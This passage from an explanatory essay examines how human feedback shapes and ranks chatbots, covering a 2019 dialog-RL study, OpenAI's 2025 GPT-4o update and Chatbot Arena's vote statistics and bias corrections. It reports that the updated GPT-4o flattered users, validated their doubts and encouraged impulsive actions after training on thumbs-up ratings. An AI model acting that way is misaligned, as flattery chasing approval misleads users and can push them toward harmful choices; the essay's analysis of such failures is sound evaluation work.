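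An earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), also found that training on feedback increased users' positive reactions but not their ratings of quality. It used 718 ratings from a different panel of 90 crowd workers. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment ranked first among the single-reward chatbots in that study, but only fourth or fifth in the later one. The different panel may explain the change, but the researchers had also collected more training data in the meantime.

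### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

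Before the update's release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the other results. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

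The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had added to training. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate flattering answers highly, so a more flattering chatbot could score better in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown why they approved.

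OpenAI's account is informative because the company knows what it changed, but the account isn't an experiment. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of each change and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. The expert testers were right in this case, but one case isn't enough to show that a few experts are generally more reliable than a large sample of users.

### Millions of votes

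Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes on a much larger scale than any panel, and had collected more than five million by February 2026. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), which started the site, describes ranking the systems with the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives each system a single score, estimated from all its votes, whereas a reward model scores each response.

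Even with so many votes, neighbouring systems can have very similar scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. In that example, the systems ranked fourth to eighth were 8 points apart. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, an 8-point lead means winning 51.2% of votes.

A few bad votes can therefore change the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are poor quality, systems can move up to five places. Bad votes may come from visitors who don't care which answer wins or from people trying to promote a particular system.

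Companies can also affect the ranking by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing on the site, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to its data. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a system, each with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The best of the ten will win, on average, about 52.4% of its votes by chance alone, which adds about 17 points to its score.

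Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions anonymously. If a company later releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes correct the error from picking the luckiest version, because the company didn't use them to make its choice. But a version that won because it suits visitors' tastes will keep its advantage.

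Arena also adjusts for some biases. Its style-controlled rankings remove the estimated effect of an answer's stylistic features on votes. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from a new format in which an ordinary chat turns into a comparison of two systems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and systems from the company whose system the visitor had been using. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry model. Since June 2026, a separate ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, has included evidence from users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt.

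These corrections work only for biases that someone has thought of and recorded. Arena records which answer was on the left, but votes alone don't show which answer was true. Suppose two systems are equally good and 5% of visitors always choose the more flattering one. That system will win 52.5% of the votes on average, whether 500 people vote or five million. With 500 votes, the margin of error is more than 4 percentage points, so the result looks like a tie. With five million, it is about 0.04 points, and the flattering system appears to be the clear winner. Collecting more votes reduces sampling error but not shared bias, which developers can find only by comparing the votes with other evidence, such as answers that someone has checked.
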